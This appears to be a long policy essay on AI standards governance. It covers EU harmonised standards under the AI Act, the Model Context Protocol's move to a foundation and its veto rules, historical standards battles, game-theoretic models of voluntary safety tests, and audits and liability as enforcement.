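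Funding also gives public authorities leverage over the three standards bodies. The Commission and four non-EU countries cover part of the bodies' costs, and ETSI's share of this money fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023. Nobody has publicly explained the cut, so it is better evidence of how much leverage the funders have than of deliberate pressure.

The Commission also influences standards by negotiating the wording of its requests before sending them and by attending meetings. It has admitted to being far more involved in AI standards than usual. Participants told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had spoken up when drafts conflicted with the Act, though the researchers treat this cautiously because it comes from few sources. Outside consultants normally assess finished standards, but the Commission took on this job itself for AI.

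These powers are much weaker at ISO and IEC, where some committees have refused to admit European trade unions and small-business groups. This also limits public control in Europe, because 35% of CEN's standards came directly from ISO and 81% of CENELEC's came directly from IEC, according to CEN-CENELEC's figures from 2023.

Hennessy and Mügge warn that heavy intervention could damage trust in European standards. A committee that expects the Commission to overrule it may attract fewer good engineers, and other governments may copy the method for worse purposes. However, the Commission can hardly avoid intervening if a standard will determine what a fundamental right requires.

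### Two judgments from the EU's highest court

In the first case, James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite and swelled, which cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text that a private body had written.

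The Court ruled in 2016 that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. CEN had written the standard at the Commission's request, the Commission had published its reference, and the standard had legal effects through the presumption. But the Court also held that the presumption did not bind an Irish judge deciding whether the stone was fit for sale under contract law. For AI, this means courts can interpret a standard's clauses, and following a standard will not necessarily defeat a private claim.

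The judgment strengthens the case for public control, since it is hard to justify letting a private committee decide the content of a text that is part of the law. Critics also cite *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment that barred a European institution from giving wide discretion to private bodies. Defenders reply that harmonised standards are voluntary and that the Commission decides whether to cite them, though this defence depends on the Commission checking the standards properly.

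The second case concerned free access to standards. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect commercial interests, including copyright, and the EU's lower court agreed. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to read rules that form part of EU law and check whether a product complies.

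The judgment gave the public a right to ask the Commission for free copies of these texts. The June 2025 request warned CEN and CENELEC that the judgment could apply to AI standards too. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order CEN's members to stop selling them, and the judgment does not cover ISO standards that have no such role in EU law. A rejected job applicant could therefore read the limit on the miss rate for free, but only after the committee had finished, and she would have no more say in setting it than before.

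The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a Commission proposal from October would make standards developed under EU law available free of charge in dedicated repositories. Parliament and member state governments still have to approve it.

### Late standards and a later law

By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays. In June 2025 the Commission's second request gave them until 31 August, barely ten weeks, and they missed that deadline too. In October they announced that a small drafting group would finish six of the most delayed texts. According to Nannini and colleagues, these texts could go straight to publication after a successful public enquiry. Several national bodies, including the American one, objected to this shortcut.

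The Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, 41 months after its first request. The other nine subjects still had no harmonised standard.

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 caused part of the delay, holding up work on quality management for more than a year. BSI (2026) lists legal duties that 42001 does not cover, including reporting serious incidents. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of delaying on purpose to keep the work at ISO. They offered no proof, and the novelty of the subject could explain much of the delay.

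The late standards then delayed the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. This package linked the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, denied that the EU was retreating from its rules.

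In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed dates for the duties to apply, which are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) puts the delays at sixteen and twelve months. Providers won't have to comply without detailed guidance, but job applicants will wait sixteen months longer for protection. When a law depends on a private committee's text, the committee has some influence over when the law starts, even if no member intends this.

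### Two ways around the committee

Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can write common specifications itself if CEN and CENELEC refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that falls short, for example on fundamental rights. Providers that follow these specifications get the same presumption of conformity as those that follow harmonised standards.

The Act treats this power as a last resort. Its preamble says that before stepping in, the Commission should consider whether technical complexity caused the delay (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). When CEN and CENELEC fell behind, the Commission extended the deadline and later proposed postponing the duties. The power is still useful as a threat, but a weak one if the committee expects another extension.

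The October proposal would clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also allow wider use of outside technical specifications and let other standards organisations contribute to urgent work. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026), the aim is to cut the average time for a standard from about six years to four. If the outside specifications came from industry consortia, however, the reform could speed up the work by giving companies another way to shape EU law.

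For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the Act provides for a Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. The Commission's AI Office put independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, in charge of the drafting. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest. The experts released a first draft in November 2024, and the final text followed in July 2025.

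Corporate Europe Observatory criticised the process for giving model developers workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. Its article appeared six months before the final text, so it can't show how much of what the companies wanted ended up in that text. But the chairs were appointed by a public authority, unlike a company's employee on a standards committee.

The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. Developers choose whether to sign it, and following it does not create a presumption of conformity. A developer that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still meet its duties under the Act and show compliance in some other way.

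### Speed and expertise

The European evidence is mixed on whether officials are too slow to write rules for AI, as opponents of public drafting argue. The Code took eight months from first draft to final text, while CEN and CENELEC needed more than three years to produce one harmonised standard. But the Code is less exact than a standard, and the Commission misses deadlines too. The Act required it to publish guidelines by 2 February 2026 on which systems count as high-risk, and it was still consulting on a draft in May.

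A better answer is to have officials write less. In the hiring example, a public authority would have to choose the measure, the limit, the groups to check and who bears the uncertainty, which might take a page. A limit on how many qualified people a system may reject need not change with every new model, so engineers could still write the test procedures and revise them as often as they liked.

This division also helps with expertise. Officials would struggle to design a good test of whether a new model can break into computer networks, and the industry's argument is strong there. But an engineer who knows how a hiring system works is no better placed than a discrimination lawyer or a trade union to say how many older applicants it should be allowed to reject wrongly. Reviewing a standard also takes fewer people than writing one. In 2023 the Commission's own research centre identified important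 gaps between international AI standards and the Act.

The more serious difficulty is that public authorities can also serve the wrong interests. Corporate Europe Observatory itself says that heavy lobbying had weakened the AI Act before JTC 21 wrote its standards. Legislators chose the word "appropriate" themselves, perhaps because they couldn't agree on anything firmer. A government that wants chatbots to avoid criticising it could use the same authority to make that a test requirement.

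Public control therefore needs people who can challenge the authority in time. The European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, but objecting to a finished text could mean redoing years of work. Members of Parliament would have more influence if JTC 21 had to send them a short list of the value choices in each draft before the engineers built the rest of the standard around them.

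## Does openness spread control over a standard?

Many supporters of open standards think that nobody can dominate a specification that everyone may read, use and copy, because users can keep the old text and develop it themselves if the owner makes a bad change. Sceptics reply that control depends on market share and paid engineering time, whatever the licence allows, because a company that develops its own copy of a protocol may have nobody to connect to. The two sides disagree about who gets their way when users and the owner want different things.

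The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a useful test case because it has a permissive licence and began at a company that competes with many of the protocol's users.

### What MCP specifies

An AI model checks a calendar or saves a file through a program that passes its requests to another system. Like a common format for incident reports, a common protocol for these requests saves work because each application and tool has to support it only once.

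MCP defines the messages between an AI application and its tools. The application runs a client, and servers provide the tools. The client requests a list of a server's tools, and the server returns a description of each one and the inputs it accepts. When the model calls a tool, the client sends the inputs and the server sends back the result.

The MCP specification separates what messages mean from how they travel. It has two official "transports", one for programs on the same computer and one for servers that a client reaches over the web. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), messages mean the same on every transport, and anyone who wants to define a new one must meet set requirements.

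### The move to a foundation

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. The following July, Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced formal rules for making decisions, with written proposals that anyone can submit. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had co-founded within the Linux Foundation.

The top tier of paying members consists of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The Stack reports that each of the eight gets a seat on the governing board and a say in budgets. Each also has a seat on the technical committee, which reviews new projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Another 97 organisations, among them Huawei, Lenovo and JPMorgan Chase, had joined the lower tiers by February 2026, 18 as gold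 members and 79 as silver (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

The board decides on spending, recruitment and new projects, and leaves technical decisions to each project, according to the announcement of the move (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic said that MCP's governance model would stay the same. The gift therefore changed who pays for MCP and where it legally belongs, but the same people kept deciding what goes into it.

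MCP's move to LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that now hosts it, limits Anthropic's control. LF Projects must approve any change to the governance rules. Contributors keep their copyright but license their work under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. They cannot later revoke that license, so Anthropic could not start charging for the existing text.

### Who can veto a change

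The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol set up a hierarchy, which the project compares to those of open-source software such as Python.

| Role | People | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Lead Maintainers | 2 | Veto any decision; appoint and remove Core Maintainers; propose changes to the governance rules |
| Other Core Maintainers | 6 | Vote on proposals, together with the Lead Maintainers; overrule Maintainers by majority |
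| Maintainers | Varies | Run one area, such as a software kit or a working group |

The list of names does not include employers, so it does not give a full count of seats by company. According to an April announcement by Model Context Protocol (2026), Den Delimarsky, one of the Lead Maintainers, works at Anthropic, and Clare Liguori, a Core Maintainer, works at AWS. David Soria Parra, the other Lead Maintainer, co-created MCP at Anthropic. Kurtis Van Gent, another Core Maintainer, works for Google Cloud. If Soria Parra is still at Anthropic, the company employs between two and six of the eight, depending on where the remaining four work.

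The Lead Maintainers' veto matters more than the exact count. If all six of the other Core Maintainers wanted to abolish it, they would have the two-thirds of the eight-member group needed to pass an amendment. But only a Lead Maintainer may propose an amendment, so the six could not call the vote themselves. The two leads could also remove the six. The Model Context Protocol proposal for these rules considered elections and rejected them.

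Seats belong to people, not companies. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced this rule lists preventing capture by any single organisation as one reason for it. The rule stops a company from handing a seat to a more obedient employee, but it also lets a seat move between companies when its holder changes jobs. Delimarsky, for example, worked at Microsoft before he joined Anthropic.

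Anthropic's employees do not decide everything. Van Gent wrote the latest release rules, which Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) describes. New versions will come out every March and September. In the last month before a release, only critical fixes can go in, and only after a vote of all the Core Maintainers.

### What it takes to get a proposal accepted

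Anyone may write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but under the *SEP Guidelines*, a working group has to agree to sponsor it and the author needs a working prototype. The sponsor then puts the proposal on the agenda of the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks and can accept it, reject it or send it back. They consider the prototype, the benefit to MCP's users, community support and fit with the project's roadmap.

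An accepted proposal becomes final once its author has written the specification text and completed a reference implementation. If the proposal changes how software behaves, it also needs a test that the implementation passes. A proposal goes dormant if no one sponsors it within 180 days.

These sensible engineering rules filter out vague ideas and make it likely that the text can be implemented, but they also favour people whose employers pay for the work. If a proposal takes three months of work by an engineer who costs $200,000 a year, it costs $50,000 and may still fail. The Core Maintainers also look after the roadmap, and according to the Model Context Protocol blog, proposals outside its priorities wait longer and face a higher bar. An outsider can therefore get a fair hearing on a proposal but have little influence over which problems count as urgent.

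### An accepted change: no more handshakes

Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake in which they chose a protocol version and listed the features they supported. The server had to store this information for the rest of the connection. This caused no trouble between two programs on a laptop, but a large online service spreads requests over many machines, and a machine that had not handled the handshake had no record of it. Operators had to route each client back to the same machine, and if that machine failed, the client had to start again.

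"Make MCP Stateless" removed the handshake from the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's features, so any machine can answer it. The protocol's record of the proposal includes rejected alternatives. One was to keep the handshake as an option, which would have required developers to build and test two ways of doing the same thing. The change is incompatible with older versions of the protocol, although a server may support both old and new versions.

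Van Gent and Smith (2025), in *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports*, had already called these connections a bottleneck for managed services. The two led the working group on transports, and the Agentic AI Foundation identifies the group's leaders as staff of Google Cloud and the AI company Hugging Face. Google had begun selling managed MCP servers that same month. So companies other than Anthropic helped change a central part of the protocol, and they had a commercial interest in the result.

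That is decent evidence that MCP doesn't simply remain as Anthropic built it. It is weaker evidence that outsiders can win an argument against Anthropic, because Anthropic runs large services itself and may have wanted the same change. The change also affected developers unequally, since one with a single server on one machine gained little and will eventually have to support it.

### A refused change: more official transports

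The public list of Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposals has 44 entries, 43 final and one accepted. Because it includes no rejected proposals, the clearest example of a refusal comes from an older discussion. When MCP's designers replaced its web transport in 2025, they decided against adding WebSocket, a common technology for two-way connections, as another official option. They wanted few official transports because a client and a server that support different ones cannot communicate.

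Google later wanted MCP to work over gRPC, a system for calls between programs that Google created and many large companies use. *A gRPC transport for the Model Context Protocol* (Moreno and Roth, 2026) argues on Google Cloud's behalf that companies relying on gRPC have to run gateways to translate MCP's messages, and that gRPC's encoding can make messages up to ten times smaller. Spotify had already built an experimental version of MCP over gRPC for its own use.

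The maintainers did not add gRPC to MCP's official transports. Model Context Protocol's *Exploring the Future of MCP Transports* (2025), which set out their plans, kept the number at two. As a compromise, they agreed that developers could plug other transports into MCP's official software kits, and Google said it would supply the package for gRPC.

Openness helped Google here, because it could build what it wanted without asking Anthropic for a licence. But a server that uses only gRPC cannot serve clients that support only the official transports. To reach all clients, Google has to support both kinds of transport, which it can easily do. A small company could also write a package for its preferred transport, but it would struggle to get others to install it.

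### Agent2Agent

Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets one AI agent find another, give it a task and follow its progress. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in June, while Anthropic waited much longer to give up MCP. The foundation set up a steering committee with seats for companies including Google, Microsoft, AWS and Cisco. Outsiders can therefore see which companies have votes more easily than they can for MCP.

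In August 2025, IBM merged its rival protocol into Agent2Agent and received a seat on the committee. A start-up with a similar protocol but far fewer customers would probably have had less bargaining power.

### TCP/IP against OSI

AI protocols are too young to show how control of a standard develops over decades, but older standards can. TCP/IP, the set of protocols that carries the internet's data, competed in the 1980s with OSI, which ISO and the telephone administrations were developing. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department had designed TCP/IP, while national bodies voted on OSI, so control of OSI was formally spread more widely. European governments supported OSI, and from 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy products that could use it.

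TCP/IP won anyway. Anyone could get its specifications for free, and the University of California, Berkeley, had included a working version in its Unix software, which many other universities used. OSI's documents cost money, and its products arrived late. The American government dropped its requirement in 1995.

Control of TCP/IP then spread further. In 1992 the Internet Architecture Board, a small group of senior engineers, proposed basing the next version of the internet protocol on an OSI protocol. Participants in the IETF protested so strongly that the board dropped the proposal, and the community moved the power to approve standards from the board to the IETF's steering group. The community also created a committee of volunteers to choose the leaders of both groups.

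TCP/IP is the best historical case for openness, although public money paid for much of the early work on it. IETF participants gained control by changing who could approve the next version, since free access to the text was not enough to give it to them. MCP's Core Maintainers cannot make that kind of change unless a Lead Maintainer proposes it.

### Microsoft's document format at ISO

Microsoft's Office Open XML (OOXML) is the format of .docx files. In 2006, ISO and IEC approved a rival format, OpenDocument, when some governments were planning to require open formats. This threatened sales of Microsoft Office. At the end of that year, the industry consortium Ecma approved OOXML and submitted its text of about 6,000 pages to ISO and IEC under a fast-track procedure.

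OOXML failed its first ballot in September 2007, when 53% of the participating members that voted supported it, short of the two-thirds it needed. In Sweden, Microsoft's business partners joined the national committee shortly before its vote, and a Microsoft employee had offered some of them marketing support. The Swedish body annulled the result because one participant had voted twice. After many changes to the text, OOXML passed in March 2008 with 75% support. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully.

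Formal control then moved from Ecma and Microsoft to a committee of ISO and IEC, but much less changed in practice. The published standard had a "Strict" variant and a "Transitional" one that kept older features of Office. Microsoft's programs kept saving files in the Transitional variant by default, and makers of rival software had to match those programs' behavior to open their customers' documents correctly. The committee could revise the text but could not make Microsoft change the default.

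### HTML and the browser makers

The opposite happened with HTML, the language of web pages, when companies took control of the standard from a formal body. In 2004 the W3C wanted to replace HTML with a stricter language that was incompatible with existing pages. Mozilla and Opera asked it to extend HTML instead, but a majority at a W3C workshop voted against this. Mozilla and Opera then formed a group called WHATWG with Apple and did the work themselves.

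The W3C adopted the WHATWG's draft in 2007 as the basis for HTML5, but the two organisations later published different versions. Although the W3C was better known and had hundreds of members, browsers followed the WHATWG's version because the people who wrote it also made the browsers. In 2019 the W3C agreed to stop publishing a separate version.

HTML became more open in some respects as a result. Anyone can read the WHATWG's text and propose a change without paying a membership fee. But Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla make up its steering group, and a new feature normally needs support from the makers of at least two browser engines. A publisher or a disability organisation with an excellent argument may still fail to change the standard if no browser maker agrees. This case supports the sceptics, because the text and discussion became easier to access while control of the standard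 passed to four organisations.

### Patents on an open text

Even users who are happy with a standard's text may have to pay patent holders to follow it. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can make a compliant product without using the patented invention. Many such patents cover Wi-Fi and the video format H.264, although anyone can look up how both technologies work.

Motorola had promised the standards bodies that it would license its patents on the video and Wi-Fi standards on reasonable terms. In 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of products that used them, which for the video patents alone would come to $9 on a $400 games console. Microsoft sued, and in 2013 an American judge set the rate at 0.555 cents per unit for the video patents, about 1/1,600 of the $9, and 3.471 cents for the Wi-Fi patents.

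Holders of patents that a standard requires do not control its contents, but they influence who can afford to use it. They can demand more after the standard is adopted, because users would then have to redesign their products to avoid the patent. Microsoft could pay for years of litigation over such demands, but a small company might have accepted a bad offer.

MCP's licence, Apache 2.0, deals with part of this problem by having contributors grant a free licence to any of their patents that their contributions need. But a company that never contributed has made no such grant, so it could still charge MCP's users for its patents.

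### When a rival version is a real threat

The right to copy a specification and develop a rival version, which programmers call forking, only restrains an owner if users might actually leave. Their decision depends on how much harm the owner's change does, what it costs to switch and how many partners they would lose. A user should leave if

*h* > *s* + *vL*,

where *h* is the yearly harm from the change, *s* is the yearly cost of switching, *v* is the value of one connection and *L* is the number of connections lost.

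Suppose a company connects to 1,000 servers, each worth $100 a year to it. The protocol's owner makes a change that costs the company $30,000 a year, and moving to a rival version would cost $10,000 a year. If the company moves alone, it also loses connections worth $100,000 a year, so it stays. If the operators of 900 servers move too, it loses only $10,000 a year in connections, so leaving costs $20,000 a year in total and is cheaper than staying. Leaving saves money only if fewer than 200 servers stay behind.

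Large adopters can therefore threaten to back a rival version more credibly than small ones can, because others expect to follow them. Redis is an example, although it is database software rather than a standard. When its owner adopted a more restrictive licence in March 2024, AWS, Google and Oracle backed a rival version called Valkey within days. Redis returned to an open-source licence in May 2025. By contrast, the W3C's separate version of HTML put little pressure on the browser makers, because none of them had to follow it.

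Translation software can help smaller users leave. If a gateway let the company in the example reach all the old servers for $15,000 a year, the company could leave on its own at a total cost of $25,000. An owner that wants to keep its users has a reason to make gateways hard to build, for example by changing the protocol often.

MCP's users are in a fairly strong position by this measure. Google, Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI all have the engineers to maintain a rival version and enough customers to attract server operators. The rival version would need a new name, since the Apache 2.0 license does not grant trademark rights. An incompatible release also makes leaving easier, because users have to rewrite some of their software anyway. Anthropic's employees should therefore hesitate to veto something that several of these companies badly want.

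A small developer gets this protection only when its interests match those of a large company. If the large adopters all prefer a feature that makes MCP too expensive for small servers, the right to copy the text will not help much. Openness therefore seems to spread control mainly among organisations that already have engineers and customers. This is closer to what Krasner would expect than to the hope that anyone who can read a standard can resist its owner.

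### Data that would settle the question

A list of accepted proposals cannot show whether outsiders have a fair chance. Suppose employees of the founding company and outsiders each wrote 22 of the accepted proposals. If the employees had submitted 25 proposals and the outsiders 200, their success rates would be 88% and 11%.

Researchers could probably collect much of the missing information for the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Authors submit proposals publicly on GitHub, and under the project's guidelines, sponsors should record each decision there. Researchers would have to find the rejected and dormant proposals, identify where each author and sponsor worked at the time, and note who objected. Final votes would be less informative because people often settle their differences beforehand. For example, the vote on an MCP proposal about how to submit proposals was eight to none.

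The most useful cases to study would be proposals that the founding company's employees opposed. If outsiders won a fair share of these, and small companies did about as well as large ones with proposals of similar quality, the case for openness would be much stronger. If success rose with an employer's market share or with the number of engineers it paid to work on MCP, the sceptics would be right. Researchers could also compare decisions before and after the move to the foundation, or compare MCP with Agent2Agent to see whether giving seats to companies leads to different results from giving them to individuals.

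The same study would be much harder to do at ISO, because national bodies would first have to publish who employs their experts and what comments each one submitted.

Researchers also need a record of attempts to create rival versions, including those that failed. The HTML and Valkey cases are well known because large companies adopted the rival versions. Developers who copied a specification, found no users and gave up rarely appear in histories of standards, so the famous cases probably make the threat of leaving look stronger than it is.

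## When does a voluntary standard bind?

Companies follow some standards because they all want to match each other, but other standards, as Cihon pointed out, need an outside party to enforce them. A company that skips a safety test can still sell its model, and may reach the market sooner. People who expect voluntary standards to make AI safer and people who doubt it disagree mostly about which kind a safety standard is. If developers only need to act alike, publishing a good standard is mostly enough. But if each developer gains by dropping a safeguard that its rivals keep, someone has to deter them from dropping it.

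The political scientist Arthur Stein (1982) named two kinds of problem in *Coordination and collaboration*. In a coordination problem, such as choosing a common format, nobody gains by breaking the agreement once it exists. In a collaboration problem, all would do better if everyone showed restraint, but each is tempted to cheat. Stein expected collaboration to need a more formal regime that defines cheating and monitors for it.

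### Two developers and a costly test

Suppose two developers each decide whether to run or skip an expensive safety test. If both run it, each gets a benefit of 3, because customers trust AI more. If both skip it, each gets 2. If only one skips it, that developer gets 4, because it saves money and releases its model first, and the other gets 1. The first number in each cell is the first developer's benefit.

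| | Second developer follows | Second developer skips |
|---|---|---|
| First developer follows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First developer skips | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The first developer gets 4 instead of 3 by skipping the test if the second runs it, and 2 instead of 1 if the second skips it. The second developer is in the same position, so both skip and get 2, although each would get 3 if both ran the test. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A clearer description of the test would not change the result.

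A penalty could. If a developer that skips has a chance *p* of being caught and then loses *F*, following the test pays when

*pF* > 1.

If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty has to be just over 10 to deter a company, but if the chance is one in two, a penalty just over 2 is enough. Better detection can therefore replace much of the penalty. This matters because there is a limit to how much a company can lose. If it would go bankrupt after losing 8, no fine can deter it when the chance of being caught is one in ten.

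A standard can raise *p*, the chance that a breach is detected. It defines a breach, so auditors know what to look for, and it makes evidence comparable, so a suspiciously good result is easier to spot among other developers' results on the same test. Technology for monitoring how developers use their chips might raise *p* further. But a standard cannot supply the penalty, *F*. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but this hurts the developer only if customers or regulators care about the certificate.

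### Punishment by rivals

Developers that meet in the market year after year could also punish each other. Suppose both follow the test until one catches the other skipping it, and after that neither follows it again. A developer that skips the test gains 1 this year. If its rival catches it, it loses 1 in every later year, because it gets 2 instead of 3. Let *d* be the weight the developer gives to each year's benefit compared with the year before. All the later years together then count for *d* / (1 − *d*), and following pays when

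*pd* / (1 − *d*) > 1, which is the same as *d* > 1 / (1 + *p*).

If *p* is 0.1, *d* has to be above 0.91, so only a very patient developer follows the test. If *p* is 0.5, a *d* above 0.67 is enough. A standard that makes breaches easier to see can therefore sometimes hold without a regulator.

A voluntary standard that relies on repeated cooperation works badly if one developer expects to win the race outright within two years, because it will then care little about what its rivals do in year five. In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI does not meet the conditions for this kind of cooperation, which requires players to be patient, see each other's actions clearly and expect the game to continue without end. He also thinks AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons were, partly because breaches are harder to verify and more actors can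 enter the field.

Dasdan's main empirical case is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. This is weak evidence of how companies would behave, because companies, unlike armies at war, share customers and can face the same courts. Dasdan also cites Elinor Ostrom's finding that small groups with clear boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions can manage shared resources well. The leading AI developers meet at least the first of these conditions, because there are few of them.

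### Which problem do developers have?

Whether a voluntary standard binds depends on how much a developer gains by skipping a safeguard alone. Suppose customers avoid a developer that skips the test, so that skipping alone brings 2.5 instead of 4. Each developer will then run the test if it expects the other to, because running it brings 3 and skipping it brings 2.5. It will still skip if it expects the other to skip. In this case a standard and some trustworthy evidence that each developer is following it could be enough, since the developers need assurance about each other more than a penalty.

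Different parts of AI safety probably correspond to different games. Grading the severity of incidents is close to pure coordination, and delaying a profitable release is close to pure restraint. Expensive tests probably lie between the two. Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver suggests he sees the pace of development as a problem of restraint, because a company that gained by slowing down alone would not need its rivals' agreement.

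### Trade rules and government purchasing

Trade law gives international standards some force, but only over governments. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments depart from a relevant international standard only where the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows such a standard for a recognised purpose, such as safety, is also presumed not to restrict trade unnecessarily.

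In a dispute about sardines, a voluntary standard became binding in practice on the EU, a very large market, even though the EU preferred its own rule. An EU regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, while a voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius, the United Nations' food standards programme, allowed other species to carry the name with a qualifier such as "Pacific". Peru complained and won in 2002, and the EU changed its rule.

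This route is much weaker for AI safety. The agreement does not oblige governments to regulate, so a government that requires no tests does not breach it. It covers goods, but many AI systems reach users as online services. Only standards from bodies open to all WTO members count as international standards under the agreement, which would probably exclude those from the authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The WTO has also had no working appeals body since late 2019, so a government that loses a case can block the ruling by appealing.

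Governments can impose a standard on companies directly through purchasing. From the end of 2017, the US Defense Department required contractors that handled sensitive information to follow a NIST cybersecurity standard with 110 requirements. Contractors vouched for their own compliance, and in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they did not consistently follow the standard. They could lose a contract for not complying, but the department had no reliable way to detect violations. In November 2025 it began phasing in a programme that requires outside assessments for many of these contracts.

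A government purchasing rule binds only companies that want government contracts. A large AI developer can give up such a contract more easily than a small supplier that depends on defence work. A new administration can also drop the rule.

Governments can also attach a threat to a scheme they call voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. In early August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models but did not publish it. A developer that had seen the export controls applied would be reluctant to refuse the framework. This arrangement is almost the reverse of an open standard, because the penalty is serious but outsiders cannot read the rule and so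 cannot tell who has broken it.

### What the American statutes require

Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models, though the states have gone further. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan federal bills that would require audits, incident reports and pre-release tests, but none has become law.

| State law | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
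|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent compliance audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| Connecticut | Internal channels for reporting risks, and protection for whistleblowers | Adopted |

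California's law requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its safety framework, but does not name a standard it must follow. Once the developer publishes its framework, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty if the developer does not follow it, so the company's own commitments become binding. The company can still change them, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

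The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies concerned. Suppose a developer's framework promises an assessment that costs $5 million, and skipping it counts as one violation. The developer would save at least $4 million by skipping it, even if it were certain to be caught. New York's amended law sets a similar limit for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the fine alone would still be too low to deter the developer.

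Bad publicity may deter developers more than the fine. If being caught would also cost the same developer $99 million in lost business, the total loss would be $100 million, and skipping the assessment would, on average, cost more than it saved once the chance of being caught passed 5%. Illinois's audits could therefore matter a great deal even without a heavier fine. They will matter less if the auditors' findings stay private or a company's framework is too vague for auditors to identify a violation.

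Other statutes reward companies that follow a standard. In the EU, following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework or a similar recognised one. Such rewards work much like a penalty for not following the standard, and they give the company a reason to produce evidence of compliance itself.

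Two California bills from 2025 went further. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. Neither is among the state laws that Tam describes. Under SB 813, developers would have had a strong incentive to choose a weak certifier, which could have given them legal protection without demanding much in return.

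### Who pays the auditor

An audit raises the chance of catching a breach only if the auditor reports what it finds. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the firms that checked their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for a random group of factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings.

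Auditors under the old terms systematically reported readings just below the limit. Auditors under the new terms were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The limit was the same for both groups, so the change came from the auditors' incentives.

AI audits are harder to check than pollution audits. A pollution limit is a number, and remeasuring a chimney's emissions is easier than repeating a long test on a confidential model. But if AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do, the Gujarat results are a good reason to recheck a random sample of the audits.

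### Lawsuits and insurance

In an American negligence case, a court can use a voluntary standard to help judge whether the defendant took reasonable care. A published standard is evidence of what a careful company would do, but it is not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio set would have warned them about. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can lag behind what is reasonable. An AI developer could likewise follow an outdated standard and still be held liable.

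Liability can cost a developer much more than a state fine. If skipping a $5 million assessment adds a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $10 million, so a developer that had to pay for all of it would run the assessment. If victims could prove their case only a third of the time, the developer's expected cost would fall to about $3.3 million, and skipping the assessment would be cheaper. Liability also deters least where the harm could be greatest, because no company can pay more than it owns.

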